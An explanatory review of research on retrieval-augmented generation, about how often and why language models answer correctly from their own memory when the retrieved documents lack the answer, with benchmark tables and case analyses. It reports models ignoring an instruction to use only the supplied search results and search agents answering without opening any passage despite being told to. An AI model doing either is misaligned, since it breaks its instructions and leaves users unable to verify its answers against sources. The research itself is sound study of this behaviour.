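# Correct answers from a model's own memory when the retrieved documents do not contain the answer

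## What does it mean to answer correctly from documents that lack the answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text. A search component finds passages in a document collection that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer. The added passages are called the *retrieved context*. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and built an early version that searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of about 100 words each. RAG is useful because a document collection can include this morning's news or a company's own manuals, whereas a model's training ends on some date and mostly excludes private files. Readers can also check the answer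 against the documents.

Models can also answer from facts they learned in training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights or parameters, and the model can then reproduce much of what its training text contained without consulting a document. Lewis and colleagues called this store *parametric memory*, and it has grown a great deal since. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them. Without intermediate reasoning, however, these two models could not recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. The answer to an encyclopedic question could therefore often come from either the documents or the model's memory, and its wording rarely shows which.

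In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) gives the example of a user who asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The search returns a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and the model answers "William Shakespeare". The answer is true, but the biography does not support it. The model took it from parametric memory, a behaviour here called *memory fallback*. Commey counts this as a fault because users cannot verify the answer against the sources, and because memory fallback produces errors whenever the memory is wrong.

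### Sufficient context

Studying such cases requires a test for whether a context contains the answer. Relevance is the wrong test, because a passage can be on topic without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which famous laboratory housed the room that gave the "Page Not Found" error, code 404, its name. A passage explaining that the error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page is on topic but does not answer the question, whereas a passage that places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, does answer it.

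*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces relevance with a stricter property. A question Q and a context C have *sufficient context* if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to Q at all, as a place could be for a question about someone's birthplace. In the paper's plainer wording, the context must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer, so a context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

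The definition does not use a reference answer, so one can apply it to a live question whose answer nobody has written down, which is where it is most useful in a working system. A′ also does not have to be true. If the only passage about a treaty gives the wrong year for its signing, the context is still sufficient for the question of when the parties signed it, and a model that repeats that year gives a wrong answer from sufficient context. Joren and colleagues intended this, partly because the reference answers in benchmark datasets also contain mistakes.

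Many questions require joining two or more facts, and researchers call them *multi-hop questions*. The model may join facts from the context but may not invent a missing one. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguity can also make context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

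That last ruling depends heavily on the word "plausible". Nothing in the context places Ali in France, so the reader has to know that no train runs from Texas to Marseille. The definition thus allows some background knowledge but not all, without an exact line between the two. Read literally, it even makes New York a plausible birthplace for Bob, given where his mother came from. Only the separate ruling on multi-hop questions and the demand for a definitive answer exclude it.

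An older, similar test, *entailment*, checks whether the context establishes that a particular answer A is the answer to Q. The sufficiency test needs no proposed answer and checks only whether the context provides one. Any context that entails a given answer is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the reference answer. For example, if two people share a name, the context may describe one while the reference answer concerns the other. Joren and colleagues measured this difference on hand-labelled contexts. An entailment model that saw the reference answers was right in 94% of the cases it marked as sufficient, but it found only 73% of the sufficient contexts.

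### Labelling contexts with a language model

Reading thousands of contexts by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used a second language model, which they call an *autorater*, to label them. Its prompt contains the question, the context and one worked example. The model lists the smaller questions that lead to an answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and answers them one at a time. It then writes an explanation and ends with a 1 for sufficient context or a 0 for insufficient. To check the autorater, human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts. The team deliberately made these pairs hard, and an insufficient context often contained a name from the question. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the experts' on 93.0% of the pairs (87.0% without the worked example). Using the autorater's labels, the team found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62%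 of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

An accuracy of 93% on 115 pairs means eight mistakes, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 96%. Later tests measured lower accuracy. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) reports accuracies between 59.5% and 87.8% for the same method with GPT-4o on other datasets. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested the prompt with the much newer GPT-6 Luna on matched pairs of contexts, one with the needed evidence and one without. The model scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5. With yes-or-no labels, that score is the average of the accuracy on the two sides, so the model still mislabelled more than one context in five when the comparisons were close.

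The rater's errors may come from its own parametric memory. It may call a context sufficient because it has filled the gap from memory, which is the behaviour under study. The prompt from Joren and colleagues contains no instruction against this. To avoid the problem, Jain and Garimella discarded every question that GPT-4o could answer without documents, which removed more than half of two Wikipedia-based datasets. The judge prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that keeps searching until its judge finds the evidence sufficient, requires a verdict of "insufficient" whenever the context alone does not support an answer, even if the judge could answer from its training. It is unclear whether a model can reliably follow this rule.

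Verdicts also change from one run to the next. One passage used by Jain and Garimella reports that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour. On one run, a model judged the passage sufficient to answer how much the band earned from the tour. On another, it judged the passage insufficient because the $43.1 million might include other income. The second verdict is arguably better, but the dataset's label is "sufficient".

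People disagree about how explicitly a document must state an answer. An article reporting that a chief executive will step down "next year" contains the resignation date by a lenient rater's standard, but not by a strict benchmark's. When Jain and Garimella instructed their method to reject inferences and require explicit matches, its accuracy on one strict benchmark rose by more than 15%. Some of the gap between 93% and 60% may therefore reflect different standards of sufficiency rather than misreading by the rater.

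### Correct, supported, reliant

Sufficiency describes a context before anyone has answered. The answer itself can have three further properties, none of which guarantees another. It is *correct* if it is true. It is *supported* if it follows from the retrieved context, however the model arrived at it. It shows *reliance* on the context if the context helped cause it, so that different documents could have led to a different answer.

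The literature has several names for the difference between support and reliance. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "corroborative" for sources that support an answer and "contributive" for training data that helped produce it. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) apply "contributive" to whether the model relied on the prompt or its weights. They ask whether the model used the source the user intended, not whether the output is true, and they found that a model can use the right source and still be wrong.

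If one treats reliance as a matter of yes or no (it really comes in degrees), there are eight combinations.

| Correct | Supported | Reliant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A passage gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, and the model takes its answer from there. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Same passage, same answer, but the model produced "Berlin" from memory. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A passage lists the actresses in a film but not their television roles. The model takes a name from the list and adds the role from memory. |
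| Yes | No | No | A Shakespeare biography mentions only *Hamlet*. The model names the author of *Romeo and Juliet* from memory. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A passage wrongly gives Bonn as the present capital of Germany, and the model copies it. |
| No | Yes | No | An outdated page gives eight food allergens that US labels must declare (sesame became the ninth in 2023). The model answers "eight" from an equally outdated memory. |
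| No | No | Yes | A passage gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother. The model concludes that Bob was born there too, but he was born in Boston. |
| No | No | No | A product page does not mention single sign-on. The model wrongly answers from memory that the plan includes it. |

The Berlin example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). The example's two versions look identical from the outside, including the citation, so a reader can't tell from the cited page whether a supported answer came from memory. For this reason, Wallat and colleagues don't consider it enough for the cited page to support the statement.

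*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the same situation in programming. A piece of documentation correctly explains that the function `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data. If the model learned this in training, it can give the same answer without the documentation. A method that measures a passage's contribution by removing it may then score the documentation near zero, as if it were irrelevant, although it fully supports the answer.

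A model can even use both a document and its own memory within a single phrase. Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway and recorded how much weight it gave each retrieved document at each word. It gave a document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* a high weight at the word "Sun", but the weights evened out after the first word of the title. Without any documents, the text generator also continued "The Sun" into the full title. The document supported the whole title, but the model seems to have needed it only for the opening.

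A model's answer can also depend on retrieved documents that do not support it. The film in the table is *Claudine's Return*. Joren and colleagues found a correct answer, given on insufficient context, to the question of which role its star played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists actresses but contains nothing about that series, so no reader could get the role from it. Yet without the list, the model might not have identified the right actress, and then its memory of television casts would not have helped. In another of their cases, the context describes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model has to infer for itself that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

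A retrieved passage that lacks the answer could plausibly still remind a model of it. To find out whether a model has stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues show it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, cut off just before the answer, and let it continue. By design, the answer does not appear in that text, yet models complete many facts this way that they cannot produce consistently when asked directly. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the text helps, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two such tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four differently worded questions.

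Even in the *Romeo and Juliet* example, the documents may have influenced the answer. A biography of Shakespeare repeats his name, which could prompt the right answer without supporting it. Calling the answer independent of the documents assumes that the model would have given it without the biography in the prompt. That assumption is probably safe for such a famous play, but testing it for an obscure one would require removing the biography and asking the model again.

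## How often does this happen, and does memory explain all of it?

Joren and colleagues counted correct answers from insufficient context on three sets of questions. FreshQA covers facts that can change over time, and each question comes with links to web pages that should contain the answer. The team used the 452 FreshQA questions that do not rest on a false premise, plus 500 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which consist largely of multi-hop questions. MuSiQue supplies 20 text snippets per question, while for HotpotQA the team retrieved five passages from Wikipedia. They limited every context to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because a longer limit hardly raised the share of sufficient contexts. The autorater labeled 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, but only 44.6% of the MuSiQue ones.

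Four models then answered the questions with the context in the prompt. They were instructed to use only the provided search results, so answering from memory broke that instruction. Another language model compared each response with the reference answer and labeled it correct, abstained or wrong. The table gives the share of responses that were correct when the context was insufficient and, in brackets, when it was sufficient.

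| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% (89.1%) | 61.4% (83.4%) | 59.5% (71.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% (89.1%) | 49.5% (83.4%) | 49.4% (67.5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% (73.1%) | 40.4% (74.0%) | 38.3% (66.7%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% (27.5%) | 10.1% (23.3%) | 37.9% (64.1%) |

The three larger models answered between a third and three-fifths of these questions correctly (the paper's summary gives 35–62%). On HotpotQA, GPT-4o lost only 12 points when the context was insufficient. Gemma, the smallest of the four, rarely succeeded on FreshQA or MuSiQue but nearly matched Claude on HotpotQA. Joren and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's shorter contexts. Easier questions may also have helped, since many in HotpotQA need only a yes or no, or a choice between two names.

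The rates depend somewhat on how the responses are marked. When the team counted only responses that contained the reference answer word for word, GPT-4o's rate fell to 44.4% on MuSiQue and 46.1% on HotpotQA. That count is too strict because it rejects "August 13, 1896" when the reference is "13 August 1896". The marking model could be too lenient, since its instructions included a grade of "acceptable" for partly correct answers.

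### Why the choice of questions matters

Rates were much lower on the 115 expert-labelled pairs. Of the 52 pairs with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 23.1% correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma each scored 9.6%, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 7.7%. All five models abstained on at least half of these questions. With only 52 questions, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 36%, but even 36% is far below its 59.5% on HotpotQA.

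The team had chosen questions that depend on the context, some of them from PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and works. A model is less likely to remember such facts, and it is unlikely to guess a name or date correctly when the question is open-ended. By contrast, GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions without any documents (*closed-book*). The rate of correct answers from insufficient context therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. A company whose staff ask about its own unpublished manuals should expect a rate nearer the lower figures, or lower still.

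The labels also came from different sources. Experts judged the 115 pairs, while the autorater judged the contexts behind the table and must have marked some as insufficient that contained the answer. On the expert-labelled pairs, about 4 in every 53 contexts that it marked as insufficient contained the answer. If the same share held for MuSiQue, these mistakes would contribute about 6 of GPT-4o's 61.4 points. Even if a third of the labels were wrong, they would contribute only 28 points, so labelling error inflates the rates but cannot account for most of them.

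### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all four in the table. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 1,000 questions that they generated from Wikipedia articles from 2024 and 2025. Each question was based on a sentence for which a Wikipedia editor had cited a source, and the team treated the cited pages as the documents the search should find. Each model received five retrieved documents and could say "I don't know". When the search had missed at least one of the cited pages, GPT-5 still answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, answered 18.1% incorrectly and declined to answer 26.5%. GPT-5 mini answered 45.3% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, answered 29.7% correctly and declined to answer 52.0%.

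These figures resemble those from 2024, but they are not directly comparable because the context can still be sufficient when a source page is missing. Another retrieved page may state the same fact, and where an editor cited two pages for one fact, either may be enough, which raises the rates. A fifth of the questions rest on a false premise that most of the models seldom noticed, which lowers them. GPT-5's 55.4% therefore does not measure how often it fell back on memory, but it does confirm that models can often answer correctly after an incomplete search.

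Closed-book scores show more directly how much newer models could answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several search agents, models that decide what to look up, with their search tools removed. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without search and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. Models can also differ widely on ordinary benchmarks. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave the exact reference answer to 36.65% of 3,869 questions without retrieval, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers had Qwen write the answers in their experiments because they could not have separated the effect of better searching from DeepSeek's prior knowledge.

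A model with more knowledge does not necessarily abstain less. Joren and colleagues were concerned that models abstained less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question without documents and only 18.6% with them. But most FreshQA contexts were sufficient, so much of that drop was desirable. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) separated out the cases where abstention is the right response. They asked 27 models about features of the video game *Minecraft* that were too new for the document collection and, as far as they could establish, for the models' training. Here, documents raised the average abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. Passages that cover the topic but lack the fact seem to help a model detect that the fact is missing. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it abstained.

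### Eight explanations

Joren and colleagues read through cases where a model answered correctly even though the documents lacked the answer, and they arrived at eight explanations. Several have little to do with recall from training, which is the obvious explanation.

A model can answer some questions correctly by luck. A guess has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question, such as whether the United States has a total eclipse this year. Questions with few possible answers, such as whether the band Chvrches or the band Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members, are not much harder to guess. When a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to choose the interpretation the reference answer assumes. For example, one question asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* without specifying which cast member.

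*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates this kind of luck by using pairs of situations that look identical to the model but differ in a hidden value, so the same answer is right in one and wrong in the other. In 21 of the 64 cases where the model needed to look up further evidence, it gave a definite answer without doing so. Eleven of those answers were right and 10 were wrong. A score based only on correct answers would have counted the 11 as knowledge.

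Models can also make educated guesses. Thakur and colleagues asked models their questions about new *Minecraft* features without any documents, to check whether the answers had leaked into training. Depending on the model family, 7.6% to 19.8% of the answers were correct. The best score came from GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends before the first of the relevant pages appeared, so it cannot have remembered the facts. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the models guessed from the game's older rules. For example, someone who knows which enchantments iron tools accept can guess that new copper tools accept them too. Such an answer does draw on parametric memory, but of a general pattern rather than the fact in question.

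Three of the explanations involve memory more directly. The model may know the answer and be able to give it closed-book. It may find part of a multi-hop chain in the documents and supply a missing fact from memory, as with the television role of the actress in *Claudine's Return*. Or it may infer a connection that the documents leave open, as with *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* and the Mickey Mouse series. In the last two cases the model may need both the documents and its memory, so a closed-book test could miss what memory contributed.

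The two remaining explanations are that the autorater mislabeled a sufficient context as insufficient, or that the marking model accepted a wrong answer. Some questions require so many steps that the autorater may have made a mistake. One asks how many cyclists have won all three of women's cycling's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year, and the context lists races and winners that the reader must compare year by year. If those lists are complete, the context was sufficient and the model reasoned correctly from it.

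### Does "mostly memory" follow?

Joren and colleagues do not report how many cases fall under each explanation. They write in the text that knowledge from training "only explains part of the story", and in the caption to their list of explanations that closed-book knowledge, in their view, "mostly explains" the 35–62% rates. The two statements are compatible, but they rest on different evidence.

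For the first statement, the team removed every question that a model could answer closed-book and found that some correct answers from insufficient context remained. They had expected memory to account for more and called the result surprising. They do not say how many answers remained, so the finding shows only that closed-book knowledge does not explain all of them.

The second statement rests on how often models answer correctly without documents (closed-book). GPT-4o's results on HotpotQA allow a rough check. It answered 48.0% of all the questions correctly closed-book, and 59.5% of the insufficient-context questions correctly when given the documents. If its closed-book rate was the same on those questions as on the rest, and if the documents never turned a correct closed-book answer into a wrong one, recall would explain about four-fifths of its correct answers on the insufficient-context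 questions.

Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second probably overstates the role of memory, because poor documents can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. When Do and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book but for which the search had failed, GPT-4.1 was still correct on 68.9%, GPT-5 on 87.9% and gpt-oss-120b on 90.0%. If GPT-4o kept its answers at GPT-4.1's rate, recall would explain 33 of its 59.5 points on HotpotQA, which is still just over half. Some of the closed-book successes must also be lucky answers to yes/no questions, which would lower the share further.

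A more basic weakness of the closed-book test is that it measures what a model can produce on request, which may differ from what it used to answer with documents. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared the two by editing facts in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, so that an answer from memory would differ from an answer from the passage. The model could state the original fact without documents for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them and drew on memory for only 29 (13.2%). These passages contained an answer, and a model may rely on memory more often when they contain none. Still, the result shows that a correct closed-book answer is not enough to conclude that the open-book answer came from memory.

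Closed-book failure is also poor evidence that memory played no part. In the same test, the model drew on memory for 2.9% of the 205 claims that it had been unable to produce without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question closed-book, so removing its closed-book successes leaves all of its correct answers from insufficient FreshQA contexts in place. It is unlikely that memory contributed to none of them. The model may have declined because the facts change over time, then answered once it was given a few web pages. A passage may also have helped it recall a fact that it could not recall from the question alone, as the results of Calderon and colleagues on stored but unrecalled facts would suggest.

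Do and colleagues measured how often models are correct when closed-book memory does not account for the answer. They used questions that a model had answered wrongly closed-book and for which the search had also missed a source page, and called this group "hopeless". Excluding questions with false premises, the eight models still answered 40.2% to 54.2% of these correctly. The paper suggests that other retrieved pages may contain the answer or help the model deduce or recall it.

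The results across models favour the first explanation. On questions with English sources, GPT-5 scored 41.9% closed-book and GPT-4.1 mini scored 11.4%, yet in the hopeless group they scored almost the same, 53.7% and 54.2%. If the documents were mainly helping the models recall what they already knew, GPT-5 would probably have gained more. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model has its own hopeless group, and GPT-5's contains questions that were too hard for a stronger model. An autorater could have settled the question by checking whether the retrieved pages were sufficient.

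Another approach is to test models on subjects they cannot have learned about. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real people and things with documents about fictitious counterparts. If memory explains most answers given when the documents are insufficient, models should decline to answer far more often in the fictitious setting. They tended to decline more often there, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the few deviations that barely reached significance were in different directions.

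Memory is therefore the most likely single explanation for GPT-4o's results on HotpotQA, especially if we count the facts it added when the documents covered only part of a reasoning chain. The evidence does not establish this for other models and datasets, and the closed-book test cannot be used to check it on FreshQA.

### Agents that answer without opening a document

Joren and colleagues put the passages in the prompt in all their experiments. A search agent has to fetch passages itself, and it can stop before it has seen the evidence. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, search agents gave 1,150 correct answers, and 201 of them (17.5%) lacked part of the required evidence. It is unclear from this count whether the missing part came from memory.

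In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that search, see a list of results and answer without opening any of them. The agents had two tools. One searches a collection and returns up to five passages, each shown as an identifier and a snippet of the sentences most relevant to the query. The other opens a passage in full. The instructions required the agents to open at least one passage before answering, unless a snippet already contained the exact answer. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini answered 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA). GPT-5 mini did so at two levels of reasoning effort.

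At its lowest effort, GPT-5 mini answered 21.8% of HotpotQA questions, 26.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 65.5% of MuSiQue questions without opening a passage. Already knowing the answers does not explain this well, because its answers to these questions were correct 58.1%, 42.1% and 22.5% of the time, well below its overall accuracy of 79.6%, 64.4% and 34.2%. When Roh and Han changed the software to reject any answer given before the agent had opened a passage, accuracy on the questions it had answered without reading rose by 15 to 20 points.

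More reasoning did not reliably lead models to read more. GPT-5 mini made fewer such errors at medium effort, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash skipped reading more often when Roh and Han allowed it 1,024 tokens of hidden reasoning than when they allowed none. The increase was 43 percentage points on MuSiQue, and the model gave fewer correct answers on all three datasets.

Roh and Han examined 282 of the correct unread answers to find out where they came from. All 282 were from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two datasets that mark which passages contain the supporting evidence.

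| What the search had returned | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing connected to the supporting evidence | 34 | 12.1% |
| A snippet in which the correct answer was visible | 55 | 19.5% |
| The supporting passage, without a word-for-word match for the answer in the snippet | 193 | 68.4% |

Roh and Han consider the 34 answers in the first row consistent with parametric memory, though a few may be lucky guesses. For the third row, they suggest the agent may have combined information from several snippets. It may equally have recognised the topic and answered from memory, and a record of searches cannot show which happened.

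The boundary between the second and third rows is also uncertain, because it depends on how much of each passage counts as its snippet. For this analysis Roh and Han used the first 300 characters, but the agents had seen a selection of relevant sentences, which could come from anywhere in the passage. In a wider sample that included MuSiQue, the share of correct unread answers that were visible in the results was 8.7% with 100 characters, 21.1% with 300 and 73.0% with the whole passage. Many answers in the third row may therefore have been visible to the agents in the search results.

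The agent gave 980 wrong answers without opening a passage. In 58.5% of these, the answer appeared in none of the retrieved snippets, and in another 5.1% the agent had not searched at all. By contrast, the correct answers mostly came after a search that had found the right passage, though it is unclear whether the agent needed that passage.

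## How does a model complete a chain of reasoning when documents supply only part of it?

The film *Claudine's Return* starred Christina Applegate, who played Kelly Bundy in the television series *Married... with Children*. To answer the question from Joren and colleagues about the star's role in the series, a model has to take two steps, or *hops*: from the film to the actress, and from the actress to her role. The question does not name Applegate, so the model has to identify her first. Researchers call an intermediate answer such as Applegate a *bridge entity*.

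The retrieved list of actresses covers only the start of this chain.

| Link | In the documents? | How the model can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The film's actresses | Yes | By reading |
| Which of them appeared in the series | No | From memory, or by picking a name from the list |
| Her role | No | From memory, or by picking one of the main female characters |

*Bridging* means supplying a missing link from memory or by guessing. *Married... with Children* had three main female characters (Peggy Bundy, Kelly Bundy and their neighbour Marcy), so a model that knew the characters but not who played them would guess the right one about one time in three.

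### Four routes to the right answer

The most obvious route is recall. The model reads Applegate's name and remembers that she played Kelly Bundy.

A model can also infer a link that no document states, such as that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Such inferences are usually safe when a name indicates the link, but the same tendency leads a model to conclude that Bob was born in the same place as his mother.

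A shortcut skips a step in the chain of reasoning. The words "actress" and "*Married... with Children*" may be enough for the model to answer Kelly Bundy, one of the best-known characters in the series, without using the film. Finally, the model may guess.

All four routes can produce the same answer, but they can lead to different answers when the question changes. Suppose the question named a film starring Katey Sagal, who played Peggy Bundy, and the documents listed that film's cast. A model that remembers who played whom would answer "Peggy", while a model taking the shortcut would still answer "Kelly". Detecting a guess takes several such films, because a model can guess correctly more than once.

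### Disconnected reasoning

Researchers studied reasoning shortcuts before language models could answer much from memory. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) named one kind *disconnected reasoning* in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India became independent that year. A careful reader would use the date in the first passage to find the country in the second. A model can instead look for the only country that became independent at a stated time and answer "India" without considering the Cold War.

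To measure this, the team gave a model each question twice, once without the first supporting passage and once without the second, and kept the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was correct, the model could have solved the question without connecting the two passages. When a question has *n* supporting facts, they can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways (one for two facts, seven for four), and success on any split counts as disconnected reasoning.

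XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA in F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. The test showed that only 17.5 of those points required connecting facts. A much simpler model earned about as many points by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent progress came from better shortcuts.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model for using facts stored in its memory. A model given only the passage about India may supply from memory the fact that the Cold War began in 1947 and connect the two facts properly, yet the test counts this as disconnected reasoning. This weakness matters more today because recent models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so for them the test would fail to distinguish bridging from shortcuts.

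The team also proposed a remedy that turns each question into three versions, one with both supporting passages and two that each lack one of them. A model earns credit for its answer only if it correctly labels all three versions as sufficient or insufficient. Even when the team trained XLNet to exploit disconnected reasoning, its score fell from 59.8 on the original questions to 40.7 on the new ones. The format also makes memory less of a problem, because a model that knows the answer must still detect whether a passage is missing.

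Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the *MuSiQue* dataset by joining single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. They chose combinations in which one step depends on the answer to another. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. A stricter version adds unanswerable counterparts to the questions.

These changes make it harder to take shortcuts through the text, but a model can still remember the missing fact. *DocHop-QA* (2025), a dataset whose questions span several scientific documents, tests for this by giving a model only the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10.2 this way and 48.5 when it also had the necessary evidence, while people with the full documents scored 58.6. Memory helped little there, although a larger model might remember more.

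### The odds of completing a chain

To see why the number of missing hops matters, suppose for illustration that a model always reads a documented hop correctly and recalls a missing one with probability 0.7.

- With one hop documented and one missing, it answers correctly 0.7 = 70% of the time.
- With two hops missing, the figure is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.
- With three missing, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

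The calculation assumes that recalling one fact does not affect the chance of recalling the next, that the model always connects the facts it has, and that it never guesses. If the model instead guessed among three equally likely roles whenever its memory failed, its success rate with one missing hop would rise from 70% to 80%.

A model that knows every fact in a chain can still fail to join them, which sometimes lowers its accuracy by a lot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions of two to four hops without documents. For 2,508 chains, it answered every single-hop question correctly, but it answered the full question correctly for only 1,214 of them (48%). If knowing each fact were enough, the rate would have been 100%. It was 59% for two hops and 41% for both three and four. A document that names the bridge entity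 probably reduces this loss, because the model then has fewer facts to join from memory.

The model may not work through the hops in order. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Liu and colleagues copied its internal state at different layers into another prompt to see which names it would produce. On four-hop questions, they could recover the final answer at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which they could recover at the word naming the question's subject only from layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them. They did not find this reversal in two-hop questions such as the one about *Claudine's Return*.

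With documents, accuracy falls as the facts for more hops are missing. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini break MuSiQue questions into smaller ones and retrieve three passages for each. A separate classifier flagged hops whose passages seemed to lack the necessary fact. The last column below shows what accuracy would be if each flagged hop reduced it by the same proportion as the first.

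| Flagged hops | Questions | Correct answers | With a constant loss per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 556 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 868 | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 690 | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 255 | 38.8% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 47 | 8.5% | 24.2% |

As the number of flagged hops rises to three, accuracy falls more slowly than it would if each one caused the same loss, perhaps because shortcuts and guesses can replace several missing facts at once. Accuracy drops sharply at four flagged hops, but that result comes from only 47 questions, all of which have four hops, with none supported by the documents.

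The table also implies that about 70% of the system's correct answers were to questions with at least one flagged hop. We can't conclude that 70% were bridged, because the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of hops and Mo and colleagues did not test what the model knew without documents. Still, a system that could use only the retrieved documents would have done much worse on these questions.

### When a document supplies the missing name

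A model may know Applegate's television role but not that she starred in *Claudine's Return*, a fairly obscure film. Once the cast list supplies her name, the model can recall the role and answer a question it could not have answered closed-book.

As an invented example, suppose a model recalls the star of such a film 20% of the time and an actress's television role 90% of the time. Without documents, it recalls both facts 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. With the cast list, it needs to recall only the role, so it succeeds 90% of the time. For 72 of every 100 questions, it would be wrong without documents and right with them. A closed-book test would count none of those 72 as answers from memory, even though the model recalled the actress's role each time.

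This helps explain why Joren and colleagues still found correct answers from insufficient context after removing every question the models could answer without any documents. They describe cases where the context "bridges gaps in the model's knowledge" without answering the question.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such partial help on a larger scale in *From Storage to Access*. They turned documents into a graph of short facts called *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Claudine's Return – starred – Christina Applegate". For each question, they retrieved up to ten triples and deleted any that contained the answer. They then trained a model to add triples, and an untrained copy of the model answered from the combined set. The model being trained earned a reward when the copy answered correctly, so it learned to add facts that completed the chain.

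GPT-4o then judged whether each added triple followed from the retrieved ones. Across six models from the Qwen family, it judged that 80.3% to 95.8% of the added triples did not, and Ying and colleagues attribute these to the models' memory. The retrieved triples also helped the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it answered 30.1% of questions correctly when it wrote triples from the question alone and 36.2% when it also had the retrieved ones.

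The figure of over 80% may overstate how much the models knew, because GPT-4o judged whether a triple came from the graph, not whether it was true. Invented facts therefore also counted as coming from memory. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had one of the highest shares (95.0%), but it was also the only one whose answers training did not improve, so it probably invented many of its triples. The experiment shows that most of the triples the models produced were not in the documents, but it doesn't show how many were true.

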